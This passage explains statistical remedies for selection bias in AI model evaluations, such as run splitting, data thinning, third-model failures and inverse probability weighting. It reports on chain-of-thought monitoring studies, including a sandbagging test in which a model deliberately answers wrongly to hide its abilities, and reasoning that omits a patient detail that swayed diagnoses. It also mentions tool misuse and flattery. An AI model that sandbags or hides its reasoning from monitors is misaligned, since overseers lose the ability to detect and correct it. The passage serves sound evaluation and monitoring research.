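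This drift can distort a version comparison if an evaluator reuses human labels collected when the old model came out. If the rejection rate rises by 1.40 points a month, a new model of the same quality graded six months later would have a rejection rate about 8 points higher. That would make the new model look worse, whereas selecting the old model's failures usually makes the new model look better, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The evaluator can avoid the drift by having the same people grade both versions' responses in the same weeks. If she has to compare results from different periods, she can include a fixed set of old prompts and answers in every round and use the change in their scores to adjust the other scores.

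## How can categories be defined without the tested responses?

A better grader corrects the labels but not the choice of prompts. If the old model's failures determined which prompts are in the test, the evaluator also has to change how she picks them. The simplest remedy is to keep the category but compare the models on new responses, rather than the ones used to pick the prompts.

### Splitting the runs

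Suppose a researcher has ten responses from each model to every prompt and wants to compare the models on prompts that the old one usually fails. She randomly splits the old model's ten responses to each prompt into two halves. She puts a prompt in the category if at least three of the five responses in the first half failed. On those prompts, she compares the old model's other five responses with the new model's responses. Then she swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two results.

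Statisticians call the swap cross-fitting. Every response counts towards the result, but she never scores a response on a prompt that it helped to select. The two results share data, so she can't treat them as independent when she calculates a margin of error. To estimate that margin, she can draw a new sample from her prompts many times, with repeats allowed, redo both selections each time, and see how much the average varies.

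On the invented 1,000 prompts from earlier, this rule selects about 51. The old model fails in 69% of the responses used to select them and 49% of the held-back responses. An identical new model also fails 49% of the time, so the false difference is gone. But a new model with the same overall failure rate and separate weak spots fails only 5% of the time. More runs would not remove that 44-point gap, because it reflects real differences in which prompts each model tends to fail.

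### Splitting a single response

An evaluator who stored only one response per prompt has no second response to hold back, but statisticians can split some single measurements in two. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld et al., 2023) covers families of distributions in which the sum of two independent draws belongs to the same family. Data thinning splits a single draw from such a family into two independent parts that add up to the original.

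Suppose a response contains 12 false claims, and such counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. The evaluator tosses a coin to assign each false claim to one of two groups. The sizes of the two groups are independent, so she can select responses by the first group's count and measure them by the second's, doubling the second count to return to the original scale.

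Run splitting is another example. The number of failures in ten independent runs follows a binomial distribution, and choosing five of the runs at random splits it into two independent counts. A researcher who recorded only that seven of the ten runs failed can still do this by writing "failed" on seven cards and "passed" on three, shuffling them and dealing five.

In *Data fission*, Leiner and colleagues (2021) also split a single data point by adding outside randomness. If a flattery score $X$ has bell-curve noise, the evaluator can draw a random number $Z$ and use $X + Z$ to select and $X - Z$ to measure. The two are independent only if $Z$ varies exactly as much as the noise in $X$, so the evaluator has to know how noisy the score is. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) similarly notes that thinning is useful in practice only when the splitting method doesn't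 depend on the unknown quantity.

None of this works for a single yes-or-no outcome. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) cites a proof by Dharamshi and colleagues that nobody can split one into two independent, informative parts. A short argument shows why. Let $p$ be the chance of failure, and suppose someone makes two parts from the outcome without knowing $p$. The chance that the first part takes some value is $a_0 + (a_1 - a_0)p$, where $a_0$ is its chance after a pass and $a_1$ its chance after a failure. Write $b_0$ and $b_1$ for the same chances in the second part. If the parts are independent, the chance of seeing both values together is

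$$[a_0 + (a_1 - a_0)p]\,[b_0 + (b_1 - b_0)p]$$

which contains the term $(a_1 - a_0)(b_1 - b_0)p^2$. But that joint chance is also an average of its value after a pass and its value after a failure, weighted by $1-p$ and $p$, so it can't contain $p^2$. The term must therefore be zero for every pair of values, which means that at least one part looks the same whether the response passed or failed.

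Leiner and colleagues offer a weaker method for yes-or-no data, in which the two parts are dependent. The evaluator flips each recorded outcome with a known probability, selects prompts using the altered copy, and then analyses the original outcomes while allowing for their link to the copy. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on every prompt and she flips 20% of the outcomes. The copy shows a failure for 26% of prompts, and on those prompts the original response failed 31% of the time. That is closer to the true rate than the 100% she would get by selecting on the original failures, but it is still about three times the true rate until she corrects it. According to the *Discussion*, their version for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no data, doesn't let researchers draw conclusions about the quantities they want to know.

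An evaluator who still has access to the old model can avoid these difficulties by running it again.

### How monitoring tests split their responses

Some developers already split runs in the chain-of-thought tests described earlier, where a monitor looks for signs that a hint influenced the answer. The test makes sense only on prompts where the hint has an effect, so evaluators first filter out the others.

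At first, Guan and colleagues kept every prompt where the target behaviour was more common with the hint than without it, and then scored the monitor on the same responses. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why they changed this rule. A hint that does nothing will still appear to have a positive effect about half the time. Suppose that on 900 of 1,000 prompts, the model gives the hinted answer half the time with or without the hint. With 30 responses per condition, about 400 of those 900 would pass the filter.

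A stricter filter on the same responses would remove most of the 400, but it would exaggerate the effects that remain. If a hint raises the rate of an answer from 40% to 50%, the measured increase has to reach about 25 points to be statistically significant with 30 responses in each condition, so every such prompt that passes will seem at least two and a half times as responsive to the hint as it is. A minimum effect size, such as the 5% rule in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, keeps out the weakest effects, but a prompt can still pass by luck if the rule is applied to the same responses.

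Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the open-weight model Beam, explains how this makes a monitor look less sensitive than it is. The monitor's sensitivity score compares the share of answers it flags with the smallest share that the hint could have caused. In the example, the hint caused at least a fifth of the hinted answers (10 points out of 50), so a monitor that flags a fifth of them scores 100%. If chance shifts the two measured rates to 33% and 60%, the hint seems to have caused at least 44% of them, and the same monitor scores 45%.

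Guan and colleagues now use separate responses for filtering and scoring, and Reflection follows the same procedure:

1. Generate 30 responses to each prompt with the hint and 30 without it.
2. Split each set of 30 at random into 18 responses for filtering and 12 for estimation.
3. On the filtering responses, keep the prompt only if the hint raised the rate of the target behaviour by more than 1.96 standard errors.
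4. On the estimation responses, calculate the monitor's score, leaving out any prompt where the hint no longer shows a positive effect.

Of the 900 prompts where the hint does nothing, about 29 would pass step 3 and about 12 would also pass step 4, compared with 400 under the original rule. Step 4 reintroduces some bias because it selects prompts using the same responses it scores, so those 12 prompts would show an average effect of about 19 points even though the hint did nothing. Guan and colleagues call the procedure cross-fitting, but their steps don't swap the two sets of responses.

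The new filter changed one of Guan and colleagues' results. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers wrongly to hide what it can do, the monitor's score had seemed to fall late in a training run. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of prompts qualified from roughly step 600 onwards, too few for them to report a score. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, and with the old filter, the monitor had been scored on ordinary wrong answers. The apparent fall was therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide its reasoning. The correction also does not show that monitoring would still have worked, because too little sandbagging was left to detect.

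In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 responses in each condition to find patient details that raised the rate of an answer by more than 8 points, and another 1,000 to calculate the scores. Reusing the first set would have pushed the scores in the same direction as the paper's finding. They report that on a difficult medical task, a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that the model could not have reached without writing out its reasoning, and that the reasoning almost never mentioned it.

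Bürger and colleagues show that this removes the selection bias completely. Two smaller biases remain. The score is a ratio of two noisy estimates, so it is slightly wrong on average, but this bias shrinks as the number of responses grows. The score also can't exceed 1, so chance can lower a near-perfect score more than it can raise it.

The sample has to be large because small ones are too noisy. With 100 responses in each condition, a detail that has no effect could pass the 8-point threshold up to 14% of the time, compared with about 0.02% with 1,000 responses. But the full design would have needed 23 million responses for one set of 500 patients, or roughly 1,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Bürger and colleagues reduced this number by first generating only 200 responses for each version of a case with one detail removed, then dropping the details that seemed to have little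 effect. An evaluator who does the same should exclude the screening responses from the final estimate, or some of the selection bias will return.

Splitting the responses doesn't ensure that two models are scored on the same prompts. On a test where the prompt attributes a planted answer to an authority figure, Reflection gives Beam a score of about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size, 0.5 to 0.6. Each score covers only the problems on which that model reliably deferred to the authority, so the two scores may cover different problems. When Fu and colleagues compare a model before and after training, they avoid this by using the same prompts for both and giving each prompt the same weight.

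### Rules that look only at the prompt

A held-out category definition determines membership without using the responses being compared. The most direct way is to write a rule about the prompt, such as "the user describes a quarrel and asks who was right", and have a grader apply it without seeing any model's answer.

Such a rule can still mislead if the tested models' behaviour inspired it, as with the earlier "medicines" category. If the evaluator chose quarrels because she had noticed the old model flattering people about them, she has picked a topic where the new model has plenty of room to improve. She can guard against this by writing rules that cover every prompt and reporting the results for every category, including those where nobody expected a problem.

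In long conversations, applying the rule only to the user's first message is safer, because later messages may depend on the old model's responses.

However, most prompts in such a category won't produce a failure. In the earlier harassment calculation, a test on ordinary traffic needed about 84,000 responses from each model. A rule that selected prompts ten times as risky as average would reduce that to about 8,400.

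### Borrowing another model's failures

An evaluator who needs a higher failure rate can collect the failures of a third model, C. Neither A nor B then has its own bad luck built into the set. Each model's rate on C's failures depends on how far its weak spots overlap with C's, so the gap between A and B differs from their overall gap by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(p_C, p_A) - \text{Cov}(p_C, p_B)}{\text{mean}(p_C)}$$

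The false gap between A and B is zero if their hard prompts overlap equally with C's. Suppose A, B and C each have 100 hard prompts out of 1,000, with the same failure rates as before, and 30 of A's hard prompts are also hard for C but only 10 of B's. A will fail on 13.8% of C's logged failures and B on 9.5%. This 4.3-point gap is much smaller than the 21.3-point gap between A and B on A's own failures when A answers those prompts again.

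C should come from a different family from both models, since the tests with panels of models showed that relatives of the selecting model can share its disadvantage. Even then, a strong third model may resemble the new version more than the old one, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors across companies. That would bias the comparison against the new version. The evaluator can repeat the test with several third models from different companies and see whether the result holds.

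### Selecting from both sides

She can also treat the two compared models alike. She logs one response from each model to every prompt, puts A's failures and B's failures into one set, and counts a prompt twice if both models failed on it. Both models then answer again. The expected gap is

$$\text{A} - \text{B} = \frac{\text{mean}(p_A^2) - \text{mean}(p_B^2)}{\text{mean}(p_A) + \text{mean}(p_B)}$$

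The method correctly gives a gap of zero when the models fail equally often but on different prompts, and their failures are equally concentrated. It also gives the right direction in the earlier case where B had half as many hard prompts as A and the reverse grouping check changed sign. In that case it shows B as 7.4 points better, although the true difference over all prompts is only 2.25 points.

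The method gives misleading results when one model's failures are concentrated on fewer prompts than the other's. If B failed only on A's hard prompts, 95% of the time, it would look 33 points worse than A even though both fail 9.5% of the time overall. This happens because squaring the rates gives extra weight to prompts that a model almost always fails.

OpenAI used a similarly symmetric design for GPT-5.5, but did not select for failures. It took the openings of coding sessions by its own staff, some from GPT-5.4 and some from an early version of GPT-5.5, and had both models continue each one. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. More serious misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of continuations from each model. This design is fairer than using only the old model's sessions, because the model people use affects what they ask for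 and how the work unfolds.

### Prompts from ordinary use

To measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, an evaluator needs representative prompts, which none of these sets provides. OpenAI has tested the approach of Williams and colleagues more thoroughly than any other remedy here. They choose random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after the user's message, and have the unreleased model reply. They look through the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then finalise the graders' instructions and record a predicted rate for each kind. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations to see how accurate the predictions were.

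The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its comparison of random conversations with the failure-based prompts in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks bears directly on circular categories. When a rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, predictions from the random conversations were right about the direction 92% of the time. Predictions from the failure-based prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This comparison covers only nine kinds of forbidden content over a few of one company's releases, so the exact percentages could easily shift.

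The random conversations also gave useful estimates of how common each behaviour would be. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that correlation reflects the large differences between common and rare behaviours. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that their forecasts were more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

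Their worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and later observed 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. With a perfect test environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by using the previous model's conversations.

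OpenAI found the same kind of mismatch when it tested GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4's regenerated responses differed from its real ones in the same sort of conversations, and OpenAI reported "sometimes significant biases in our estimates" in the system card. An evaluator should therefore compare the new model's regenerated responses with regenerated responses from the old model, not with its record in real use. Any bias that affects both models equally will then largely cancel out. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI says it uses these estimates mainly to look for worrying deterioration, which is a reasonable use of a method with errors this large.

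Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the resulting predictions with rates from ChatGPT. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11.

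An error of that size would hide a halving of the failure rate if it affected only one version. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each behaviour, the WildChat ranking and the real one had an average correlation of 0.57. The public data can therefore help to compare versions but will often put close ones in the wrong order. For six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The old conversations contain little of that kind of work.

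Random conversations are also an inefficient way to find rare failures. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once only if its true rate is about 0.003% or higher.

### Weighting hard cases back to ordinary use

The evaluator doesn't have to choose between hard cases and an honest overall rate. If she knows each prompt's chance of entering the test, she can include many hard prompts and then give each result a weight of one divided by that chance. Survey statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Write $\pi_i$ for the chance that prompt $i$ enters the test, and $y_i$ for 1 if the fresh response fails and 0 if it passes. The estimated overall failure rate is

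$$\frac{\sum_i y_i / \pi_i}{\sum_i 1 / \pi_i}$$

Suppose a researcher has 100,000 conversations, and the old model's stored response failed in 1,000 of them. She tests all 1,000, along with a random 2% of the other 99,000. Both models generate new responses to every selected prompt.

| Old model's stored response | Conversations | Tested | Weight | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
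| Failed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Passed | 99,000 | 1,980 | 50 | 14 | 18 |

Both models fail 1% of the time. Each failure in the second row represents 50, so the old model's total is 300 + 14 × 50 = 1,000 and the new model's is 100 + 18 × 50 = 1,000. Counting only the prompts that the old model had failed earlier would make the new model seem to fail a third as often. Although those earlier failures helped determine which prompts were tested, the result is unbiased because every prompt had a known chance of being tested and both models generated new responses.

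The result depends heavily on the small counts of 14 and 18 failures. The margin of error on the difference is about half a percentage point either way, so the new model could be considerably better or worse. A simple random sample of 2,980 conversations would have been about as precise. Weighting reduces the number of responses needed only when the heavily sampled group contains most of both models' failures, and here it contains 30% of the old model's and 10% of the new one's. She does gain 1,000 hard cases to study, along with a fair estimate of the overall rate.

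A researcher can't recover the overall rate if some prompts had no chance, or an unknown chance, of entering the test. Conversations that users chose to flag have this problem because nobody knows how likely each user was to flag them. Dividing every score by the same number, such as the ten in OpenAI's fairness test, can't replace weights for individual prompts.

### Choosing a remedy

An evaluator will often need to combine these remedies. None of them corrects the grader's mistakes, so the evaluator also needs independent labelling.

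| Remedy | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run splitting, with a swap | Chance in the responses that assign the category | Different weak spots | Several responses per prompt from the defining model |
| Same prompts and weights for both versions | Differences between the sets of prompts | An unrepresentative shared set | Fewer usable prompts |
| Written rules about the prompt | Any effect of the tested responses on membership | Topics chosen because of the old model's known faults | Fewer failures per prompt |
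| Failures of third models | Chance in the compared models' responses, and most of the disadvantage from selecting on one of them | Unequal overlap with the third models | Running and grading extra models |
| Failures of both models, with fresh responses | The advantage of the model that did not define the category | A penalty for the model whose failures are more concentrated | Two rounds of responses from both models |
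| Representative prompts | Selection by failure | Differences between the test and real use | Very large samples for rare failures, and access to real conversations |
| Weighting by known chances | The excess of hard prompts in the overall rate | None from selection, if the chances are right and both models answer again | Wide margins of error when a few results carry large weights |

Readers can judge the remaining bias only if the evaluator publishes some basic facts about the test:

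- the rule for including a prompt, when she wrote it, and which models' responses influenced it
- how many prompts she considered and how many she kept
- whether every model answered again after the selection, and how many times
- who or what graded the responses, both for the selection and for the final scores
- each version's failure rate on all the prompts or on a random sample of them
- each prompt's chance of selection, if she used weights
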